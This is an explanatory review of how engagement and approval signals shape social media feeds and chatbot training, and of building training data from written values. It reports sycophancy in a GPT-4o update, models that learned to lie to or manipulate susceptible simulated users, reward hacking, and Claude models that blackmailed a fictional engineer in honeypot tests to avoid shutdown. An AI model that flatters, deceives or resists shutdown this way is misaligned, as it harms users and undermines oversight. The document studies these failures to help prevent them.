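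Likes and reposts matched people's stated values well, but replies matched them poorly, presumably because people often reply to argue. Among Democrats, the correlation for replies was slightly negative. Yet the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike, and the algorithm counts those replies as engagement and shows them more such posts. They haven't tested that explanation directly, and their data on individual engagement contain only 961 actions by 149 people.

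Outsiders may find it harder to check such weights in future. The code that X published in January 2026 uses an architecture taken from the language model Grok-1, according to PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops*. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published*, the researcher Gregor Wiedemann calls this code less transparent than it might seem. Earlier versions revealed a preference for Elon Musk's posts, but a learned model now selects the posts.

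### The case for engagement

Platforms have good evidence that people return to feeds ranked by engagement. Cunningham and colleagues describe 2020 experiments in which some Facebook and Instagram users got a mostly chronological feed. Over the next three months, their time on Facebook fell by 20% and their time on Instagram by 10%. Twitter had kept one group of users on a chronological feed since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than everyone else.

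With chronological feeds, the share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, and the rate of "marginally abusive" tweets on Twitter was about 8% higher. A chronological feed also favours whoever posts most often, and people follow far more accounts than they can keep up with. By 2016, before Instagram introduced ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

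These experiments are strong evidence against abandoning ranking, but weaker evidence for ranking by engagement. The ordinary feeds in the comparison also used quality scores to push down bad content, so some of the benefit came from those scores. Facebook's internal research found in 2019 that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to be of low quality, which suggests that the quality scores had a lot to correct.

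Workshop participants reported that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or adding text to a repost, tend to matter more for bringing people back than quick ones. That helps explain why both Facebook and Twitter gave replies so much weight. It also means that one of the best available signals for retention can be a very poor measure of what people value.

### Signals that can replace or correct engagement

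A quality score describes the post itself and is the same for every viewer. YouTube predicts whether a video is authoritative, LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares knowledge and advice, and Google pays people to rate search results. The loss of engagement can be temporary. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% but recovered within three months. When Facebook removed quality terms from some users' feeds, the largest effects came from removing those against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts, faults few people would defend. Quality is harder to define for political posts, where many users will contest the company's judgement.

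Platforms can avoid part of that judgement by asking users about individual posts, as five of the seven platforms at the workshop did. Few people see any given survey, so a model is trained to predict everyone else's answers, and its predictions are added to the formula. In the example with three posts, suppose the model predicts a 30% chance that the user would call the photo worth their time, 60% for the bus guide and 10% for the insult. Adding these probabilities to the original formula with a weight of 10 gives scores of 4.50 for the photo, 6.70 for the guide and 3.45 for the insult. The guide now ranks first and the insult last, even though comments still have a weight of 30.

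Real predictions are much less accurate. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the model accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Wording also matters, because "worth your time" is a low standard that most posts meet. Even so, when Facebook added the "worth your time" prediction to its ranking of political posts in a 15-day test in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this.

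A company can still put a business metric ahead of survey answers. Facebook trained a model on users' judgements of whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". According to Narayanan, the first version suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook launched a weaker one. Former employees have said that the company chose the question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That makes the survey less independent than it looks, since a company can try different wordings until users appear to endorse what it already planned to do.

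Another approach is to measure who approves of a post as well as how many people do. Facebook found in 2020 that comments attracting engagement from a politically mixed audience tended to be more helpful and respectful than those popular with one side. Twitter applied the idea to Birdwatch, now called Community Notes, in which users write corrections to tweets. The system favours notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other, and the company's researchers found that these notes were better at correcting false information. Such "bridging" signals work well for corrections but less well for a minority's complaint, which may be important precisely when the majority doesn't approve of it.

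Users can also tell a platform directly what they don't want, through buttons such as "see less like this". On most platforms only a few percent of people use ranking controls, and the default setting has a large influence. When Meta offered the option to hide like counts, 0.72% of people turned it on, but 35% kept it on when it was the default. The little feedback users give is still useful for training. Facebook built a model to predict when people would click the small cross that dismisses a post, and used it to lower such posts in the feed. The share of people calling posts worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Twitter also gave predicted negative feedback a high weight, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*. The main danger is that organised groups can report or dismiss posts to bury them.

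### Testing alternative feeds on real platforms

The strongest evidence on replacement signals comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had no access to the systems of Facebook, Reddit or X, so they asked participants to install a browser extension that rearranged posts from these platforms before they appeared. From September 2024 to February 2025, during and after the American presidential election, 9,386 people used either the ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives. Three of the alternatives came from a competition, and the researchers chose the other two.

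| Ranker | What it did | Participants | Change in polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | 1,312 | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults, outrage and attacks | 1,400 | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that contradict stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | 1,391 | Not significant |
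| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | 1,433 | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible and ideologically varied sources | 1,444 | −0.044 SD |

The measure of polarisation combined how warmly people felt towards each party with how comfortable they were having friends on the other side. Polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations across all five rankers. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, as they warmed to the other party and cooled towards their own. This gap has been growing by about 0.6 points a year in the United States, so the change would undo roughly two and a half years of growth.

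Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X. The increase on X is surprising if its feed already maximises the time people spend there. The Diverse Approval ranker was an exception, reducing time on X without a significant effect on the other two platforms. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can't assume every gain for society loses it business.

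An index of participants' experiences on the platforms fell by 0.038 standard deviations with the new feeds, mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. Add News was one of the best rankers for reducing polarisation but the worst for users' experience, and it didn't measurably improve their knowledge of the news. The researchers also found no effects on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. A company whose stated value was that people should enjoy their time on its platform would draw a different conclusion from this experiment than one that had promised to bring a divided public together.

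The effect on polarisation is small, but earlier studies had often found none. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram removed reshares, reduced posts from like-minded sources or restored chronological order, and none detectably changed polarisation. The exception was a ten-day experiment on X by Piccardi and colleagues, which moved hostile partisan posts lower in the feed and shrank the same gap by 2.1 points. Reordering posts by the right criterion seems to affect polarisation more than turning off a feature.

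The extension worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones, and it couldn't change what anyone posted. Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for all its users, because politicians and publishers would adapt to it, as they did to Facebook's ranker. That is plausible, but politicians and publishers might also learn to imitate whatever the ranker classifies as compassion or reasoning.

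### A newspaper that ranked by an editorial value

Social media companies are reluctant to say which posts deserve an audience because they want to appear neutral, but editors make that kind of decision every day. *Beyond Optimizing for Clicks* (Lu, Dumitrache and Graus, 2020) describes how *Het Financieele Dagblad*, a Dutch financial newspaper, tried to build one editorial value into its recommendations.

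The newspaper's model had learned from clicks. Each night it trained on the previous seven days of reading, then predicted how likely each reader was to click each recent article. Interviews and meetings with journalists, developers and data scientists produced two values that seemed both important and feasible: recommendations should be fresh, and they should be able to surprise the reader. The team decided to start with freshness, which it called dynamism, and left the click model as it was. It changed only the final ranking:

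score = 0.5 × predicted interest + 0.5 × dynamism

Newer articles received higher dynamism scores. For ten days in late 2019, the team randomly assigned 1,108 regular readers, all volunteers, to either this ranking or the old one. The measure of how much the recommended lists changed rose from 0.946 to 0.980, and the lists also became slightly more varied and more surprising. The rankings predicted readers' clicks about as well as before, with no significant difference in any of the three places where recommendations appeared.

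This was an easy way to give a value some influence, and the weight of 0.5 made the trade-off visible to editors. Putting newer articles first will almost inevitably make a list change more often, so the main measure confirmed only that the formula worked as designed. The experiment didn't test whether readers were better informed. With 1,108 readers over ten days, it could also have missed a modest loss of accuracy.

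Even a value this simple was easy to distort in the formula. The team calculated dynamism from the number of hours between the start of the experiment and an article's publication:

dynamism = 1 − 1/(1 + log(1 + hours))

The logarithm grows more slowly as the hours increase. With natural logarithms, an article published 48 hours into the experiment scored 0.016 higher than an equally interesting one published at 24 hours. By the tenth day, being a day newer added only 0.001. The preference for fresh news therefore faded as the experiment went on, although the weight never changed. Counting the hours back from the present would have kept the preference constant.

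Convenience also influenced the newspaper's choice to try freshness. The team had measured four values: freshness, surprise, the diversity of each reader's list, and coverage (the share of the paper's articles that reached at least one reader). It could calculate freshness from an article's publication time alone. Diversity depends on the other articles in the list and coverage depends on what other readers see, and computing them live would have slowed the page.

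## User approval as a reward for chatbots

Unlike a feed, which selects posts that other people wrote, a chatbot writes its own answers, so rewarding it for user approval in training changes what it tells people. Developers can measure approval by a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers shown side by side, a heart emoji or a return visit the next day. These signals favour true answers only where users can recognise them as true, so the main risk is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what pleases them at the expense of what is true or good for them.

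### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, the default model in OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates such a model. Engineers first train it to imitate good answers, then use reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, popular with users and in line with the Model Spec, OpenAI's statement of how its models should behave. The result depends on the weight of each signal.

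The OpenAI update that finished rolling out on 25 April added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

OpenAI gave no weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a bad business idea. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. The total reward is the primary score plus the weight times the approval score.

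| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.40 |

If two changes each added 0.5 to the weight, the frank answer would still win when engineers tested either change alone, and the flattering answer would win only when they combined them.

OpenAI's offline tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its safety tests mostly looked for harm by malicious users. Experienced staff also talked to the model, which the company calls a "vibe check", and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

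*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that, of several candidate versions in the A/B test, users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to come back daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the Times that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

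Users complained about the flattery as soon as the update came out. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from March, was also sycophantic, but the company would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding by going back further.

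The update violated a value that OpenAI had already written down. Fortune quotes the Model Spec in force at the time: "The assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". But no test in the launch review measured sycophancy, so a model could become more sycophantic without lowering its scores. Such tests were possible, since OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI has since promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results look good.

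OpenAI had relied on user approval to train GPT-4o before the update. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between two models' answers. Engineers kept using the method in later updates, although some staff had warned that relying on it too much could make the model unsafe.

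### Training for longer conversations and return visits

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the GPT-4o case doesn't isolate the effect of user feedback. Earlier experiments varied the feedback signal directly but used models far weaker than today's.

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on Chai, an app where people chat with characters designed to be friends, mentors or fictional figures. A chatbot with 6 billion parameters wrote four replies to each message, and a small reward model picked the one to send. Without retraining the chatbot, the researchers trained three reward models on past conversations, each with a different label. They compared these over 30 days with a version that had no reward model, using a separate group of new users for each version.

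| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The label that increased conversation length the most led to the fewest people returning. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' point that people can have long sessions without the visit being worthwhile. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points, so using both labels may not retain more people than using the second alone.

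A small filter on the chatbot's replies was enough to change the habits of real users in a live product. Irvine and colleagues assumed that people who talked longer and came back were enjoying themselves, but did not measure whether anyone was better off, which matters for an app that offers friendship.

### Training on thumbs-up from simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, because real users would have been expensive and might have been harmed. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that its developer had already trained for safety. In each round, the model held conversations, another language model rated its answers as a user might, and training made well-rated answers more likely. The researchers chose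 four settings where they expected trouble.

| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage drug use, theft and violence |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Hearing that the booking had worked | To lie about the booking or talk the user out of the trip |
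| Advice about a risky choice, such as trying smoking | Having made the choice and enjoyed it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Most people presumably don't want a chatbot to encourage their drug use, so the researchers repeated the first setting with a mixed population in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful support. The model learned to recognise these users from the background information in the conversation. It encouraged their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice, which earned more reward than treating everyone the same way. The model did this even when the background information did not describe those users as gullible.

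Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from lying, but the model then learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Scores on existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, including for the model trained with 2% susceptible users.

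The experiment shows that training can produce this kind of targeting, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real products. The simulated ratings were the main reward, whereas a company like OpenAI combines ratings with many other signals. Williams and colleagues also concede that their setup for risky choices was unrealistic. The 2% result is harder to dismiss because it requires only a few real users to reward bad advice.

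### Training to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied models that compete for approval from a whole audience. Two open models with 8 billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign messages for candidates and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who chose between pairs of messages. The researchers then trained each model on the winning messages and, in the version shown here, on the audience's comments too. They instructed the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o checked the messages for false or harmful content, and people checked the accuracy of GPT-4o's judgements.

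The table compares each model with its untrained version on products, candidates and stories that were not in the training data. A win rate of 50% means no improvement.

| Task and problem | Qwen: win rate | Qwen: messages with the problem | Llama: win rate | Llama: messages with the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: disinformation | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
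| Elections: populism | 53.0% | 26.7% → 29.9% | 54.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: disinformation | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 57.5% | 1.6% → 1.9% | 52.4% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

The problems became more common in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest relative increase was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose 189%, but this meant about three more posts in every hundred. Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. Qwen also misrepresented products more often while barely selling more, so greater dishonesty didn't always come with greater success.

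Only one result involved a human audience. When people compared sales pitches by the trained and untrained Llama models, they chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. This is close to the simulated result for sales, but it doesn't show that real voters or social media users would respond like the simulated ones.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic answers

Approval would be a safer reward if people gave flattering answers lower ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, after measuring how sycophantic 11 widely used models were. On general requests for advice, human answers endorsed what the user had done 39% of the time, and the models did so 47 percentage points more often on average. On 2,000 Reddit posts in which people asked whether they were in the wrong and readers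 voted that they were, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions, including deception and self-harm.

The human answers came from professional columnists and top-voted Reddit comments, which may be blunter than a friend would be. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates may not describe current chatbots. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the research, reports that the study appeared in *Science* in March 2026 with 2,405 participants and a gap of 49 percentage points.

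In one experiment in the 2025 version, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. Those given the sycophantic one rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Some of them may have had nothing to apologise for, but a developer who judged the two chatbots by ratings or return visits would have picked the one that made people more certain they were right.

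### What developers optimise for in 2026

OpenAI says publicly that it doesn't try to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), the company says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people did what they came to do. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

A user who returns to a chatbot every day isn't necessarily benefiting from it. Researchers at MIT Media Lab and OpenAI studied ChatGPT users and found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. The association doesn't establish that heavy use caused the harm, since lonely or distressed people may turn to a chatbot more often.

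OpenAI remained under commercial pressure to win users' approval after the rollback. It released GPT-5, a less agreeable model, in August 2025, and so many users objected to its colder tone that the company brought GPT-4o back for subscribers. In October, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, the Journal reported that chief executive Sam Altman had told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and had named LM Arena as a leaderboard to top. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing.

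The Decoder, citing a report by The Information, describes signs that engagement metrics were taking priority in the final stage of OpenAI's training. TechRadar reports that the company also took steps in 2026 to reduce teaser-style phrasing, which could keep people chatting, in the answers of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

Usage is still a goal for OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that ChatGPT fell short of a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Whether users came back daily also helped decide which version of GPT-4o to launch in April 2025. The public evidence doesn't establish whether daily return can still outweigh a poor result on sycophancy.

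### When user feedback is worth using

User feedback contains information that a developer can't easily get elsewhere. A user knows whether the code ran and whether the answer addressed the question, and OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Users also exposed GPT-4o's flattery within a weekend of ordinary use, although user ratings in the A/B test had favoured the new version.

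In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argue that paid raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users. They studied the heart emoji that people can add to answers from the Meta AI chatbot. Only about 0.1% of answers get one. New users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, and those who gave more thumbs-down ratings were less likely to be. A reward model trained on hearts also predicted changes in how often people gave hearts to new versions of the chatbot, with a correlation of 0.95 across ten versions.

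The researchers then used that reward model in training. All versions had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, as judged by reward models trained on experts' ratings. With a weight of 0.1 on hearts, users gave 9.7% more of them than with no weight. With a weight of 0.3, they gave 28% more, but helpfulness fell further. Heavy optimisation also led to reward hacking. People often use a heart to close a conversation, so the model began ending its answers with phrases like "Bye! Sending Love!"

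A small weight on approval therefore gave about a third of the improvement in hearts with little loss of helpfulness, but the safety score fell by a similar amount with either weight. Users rarely reward a refusal, even when refusing is right. A small weight may also fail to protect susceptible users. If the main reward wrongly scores a flattering answer and a frank one equally, even a tiny weight on approval will make the flattering answer score higher. Even a small share of users can be a large number of people. OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of its users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, which would be about 560,000 people.

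Delaying the rating helps when users eventually find out whether an answer was good. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement after the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. A traveller who reaches the airport without a ticket won't approve of a chatbot that claimed to have booked one. But someone persuaded by a chatbot not to apologise to a friend may never learn that an apology would have saved the friendship. Developers who collect delayed ratings should therefore ask users what happened, not just whether they are still satisfied. Han and colleagues also warn that very long-term signals, such as retention, are much harder for a reward model to predict.

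Experts can judge some things that users can't. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries to write rubrics, lists of separately checkable criteria, for scoring long conversations. Williams and colleagues point out another advantage of outside raters: a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can't adapt to one rater's weaknesses, though it can still learn to exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

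Developers need to test for the fault that their training signals encourage, and a failed test should be able to stop a launch. When the signal is user approval, that fault is sycophancy, and a general benchmark isn't enough if the model flatters only certain people. The test conversations should resemble those the model was trained on and include users who would reward bad advice. Developers should also have people read the answers those users get, since an average over all users can hide what happens to 2% of them.

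## Building training data from a written statement of values

A developer that doesn't want to rely on users' approval can write examples of the behaviour its stated values call for and train the model on them. In *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, Solaiman and Dennison (2021) set out the first full procedure for building such a dataset. They worked at OpenAI on its GPT-3 models, which continued whatever text they received and could answer a sensitive question with prejudice or false medical advice.

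### PALMS and its eighty answers

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the topics. Solaiman and Dennison picked eight sensitive ones, including health, terrorism and "human characteristics and behavior".
2. Describe the desired behaviour on each topic. On human characteristics, for example, the model should oppose unhealthy standards of beauty and treat attractiveness as subjective.
3. Write prompts. They wrote 80 questions, of which 70 covered broad subjects such as housing in San Francisco and 10 targeted topics where the model had done badly.
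4. Write the answers. A professional writer produced answers of 40 to 340 words, working from outlines for the 10 targeted questions.
5. Fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on the new examples.
6. Evaluate it on questions that are not in the dataset.
7. Add examples where it fell short, and repeat. They did this once.

They hired the writer because one of them had written the sample answers for a first attempt, and the model's output was no better than those answers.

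Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned GPT-3 models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They then asked each model five test questions per topic and collected three answers to each. Three people rated every answer from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the written description, without knowing which model had produced it. The average ratings for the largest model were:

| Topic | Before | After |
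|---|---|---|
| Human characteristics and behaviour | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Health | 3.20 | 4.56 |
| Political opinion and destabilisation | 2.38 | 3.58 |
| Relationships | 3.04 | 4.23 |
| Injustice and inequality | 2.79 | 3.87 |
| Abuse, violence and threats | 2.86 | 3.93 |
| Sexual activity | 2.98 | 3.40 |
| Terrorism | 3.26 | 3.47 |

The largest gain was on human characteristics, where the training questions included "What makes a person beautiful?" and the test questions included "Who is the most beautiful person?" But 34 of the 40 test questions had no close match in the dataset, so the model was also generalising. On 18 tests of general ability, such as arithmetic and word puzzles, its scores stayed within three percentage points of the original model's.

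To find out whether good writing alone would help, Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned control models on 100 snippets from books and Wikipedia. They scored the answers for toxicity with an automated tool. Among the largest models, the original scored highest, the values-targeted model lowest, and the control model in between. The human ratings improved more in larger models, and Solaiman and Dennison expect larger models to need fewer values-targeted examples. They suspect that these examples draw out behaviour already present in the model's original training text. If so, the method will work less well for cultures that appear rarely in that text.

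It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the values. The control snippets were not questions and answers, so the values-targeted models may have gained partly by learning to answer calmly and to the point. The researchers also chose the dataset's size by watching punctuation, answer length and whether the model answered the question, none of which measures a value. Improvement on these levelled off at around 60 examples. One published answer, chosen because its rating was close to the average for its topic, responds to a child who describes sexual abuse by a teacher. The model recognises the abuse and suggests people to tell, but also tells the child to be "very grateful" for having a choice.

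Solaiman and Dennison drew on American law and international human rights law to write the values, and they tested the models only in American English. Of the people who rated the answers, 74% were white. The two researchers present their positions as one society's, not as universal. *The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (2022) welcomes the heavy involvement of people in PALMS but warns that it takes labour, time and money, and that the values of the engineers, writers and raters matter too.

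### From a mission statement to training examples

Suppose an invented public library has this sentence in its mission statement: "We help people find out for themselves, and we never judge what they ask." The library wants the chat assistant on its website to act on it. Its staff might write this description of the behaviour:

> The assistant treats every question as fair and doesn't ask why somebody wants to know. It gives a direct answer where good sources support one, names the sources and shows the person how to check them. If good sources contradict a claim in the question, it explains this plainly, because people can't find out for themselves if it leaves out the evidence. It never reveals what anyone else has borrowed or asked.

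The description settles whether "never judge" applies to false claims as well as to questions, which the mission statement leaves open. The staff then write prompts of varying difficulty.

| Type | Prompt | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | "Where are your books on growing vegetables?" | It shows how the assistant should handle an ordinary request |
| Conflicting | "I want to treat my diabetes with herbs instead of insulin. What do you have?" | Respecting the request seems to conflict with giving the evidence |
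| Adversarial | "You never judge what people ask, so tell me what my neighbour borrowed about divorce." | The user quotes the mission statement to get private information |

A good answer to the conflicting prompt would be:

> I can reserve three books on herbal medicine for you. Researchers haven't found any herb that can replace insulin, and for someone with type 1 diabetes, stopping insulin can be fatal within days. I urge you to keep taking it while you read, and to talk to your doctor before you change anything. If you'd like to check this yourself, you can search for each herb by name in our health database, which summarises the trials, and look at how many people took part and what the researchers measured.

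This answer looks right but misses the value:

> We won't judge you, and we love helping people find out for themselves. I can reserve three popular books on herbal medicine for you today. Everyone's health is different, so it's a good idea to do your own research and speak to a professional if you have any concerns.

The second answer leaves out the danger of stopping insulin and gives the reader no way to find out about it. A hurried reviewer might still approve it because it is friendly, offers the books, echoes the mission statement and includes a disclaimer.

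PALMS would train only on the good answer. The bad answer is also useful, because some methods train a model to make one answer more likely than another, and because it helps people see where the boundary lies. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes similar pairs in the company's specification. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Providing the plan complies with the specification, and asking the user to consider the ethics first violates it.

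### Answers that reason from the specification

PALMS examples include the answers but not the description they were written to follow, so a model trained on them has to infer the rule. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the rule itself. OpenAI developed it for its o-series models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer.

Engineers first train a model to be helpful, using no safety data. They then give it a prompt with the relevant part of the safety specification, and the model reasons about the specification and answers. A reward model that also has the specification filters out poor results. Next, the engineers delete the specification from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the remaining prompt, the reasoning and the answer, so that it learns to recall the specification without seeing it. Finally, the same reward model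 scores new answers during reinforcement learning.

For the library, the prompt would include the behaviour description with the question about insulin while the model wrote its reasoning, but the description would be removed before the model trained on the result. This method doesn't require handwritten answers, but it does require a written specification precise enough to reason from.

OpenAI reports that its o1 model was better than GPT-4o and rival models both at refusing disguised harmful requests and at answering harmless requests that sounded dangerous. The models also differed in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much this method contributed.

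OpenAI did not release the policies or data, so *STAR-1* (2025) built a small public version. It wrote policies for eight categories of harm, based on the published rules of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, then gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 prompts to answer along with the matching policy. Fine-tuning on the best 1,000 or so examples improved safety scores by an average of 40% across four benchmarks and reduced reasoning scores by about 1%. The result may not transfer to a value like the library's, which seldom calls for a refusal.

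### Why explanations work better than correct actions

The most detailed public comparison of such datasets comes from Anthropic. In 2025 its researchers found that models from several companies, including its own Claude models, sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this with different kinds of training data. They tested each version on honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the opportunity, averaged over three honeypots. Tokens are words or parts of words.

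| Training data | Size | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, in which the model also explains its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

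Training on ten thousand examples of correct behaviour in situations very like the test barely helped. Adding the model's reasons to the examples made a large difference, even though its actions were equally good in both datasets.

In the advice data, the user has the dilemma and the model only helps them think it through, so the examples look nothing like the test. To write each example, a model devised a hard question about a section of Anthropic's constitution, drafted an answer, and then rewrote the answer while consulting that section. Without the final rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. The model trained on this data also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour. Training on scenarios like the test had reduced misbehaviour on the test without a similar improvement elsewhere, which is dangerous because it makes a problem harder to detect.

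Kutasov and colleagues attribute the original misbehaviour to a gap in the training data. Almost all of Claude 4's harmlessness training data consisted of plain conversations, whereas in the honeypots the model acted on its own with software tools. Adding tool descriptions to the training conversations made misbehaviour fall somewhat faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests.

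### Documents that describe and explain the values

Training data can also describe the assistant instead of showing it at work. The library might generate thousands of newsletter articles, interviews with librarians and short stories that explain how its assistant handles awkward questions and why. Developers usually train the model on such documents before it learns to hold conversations, in a stage called midtraining.

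Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about Anthropic's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably. With enough of this data, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness. The models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same material rewritten as chats. But they gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought, so they had not fully taken on the character in the documents.

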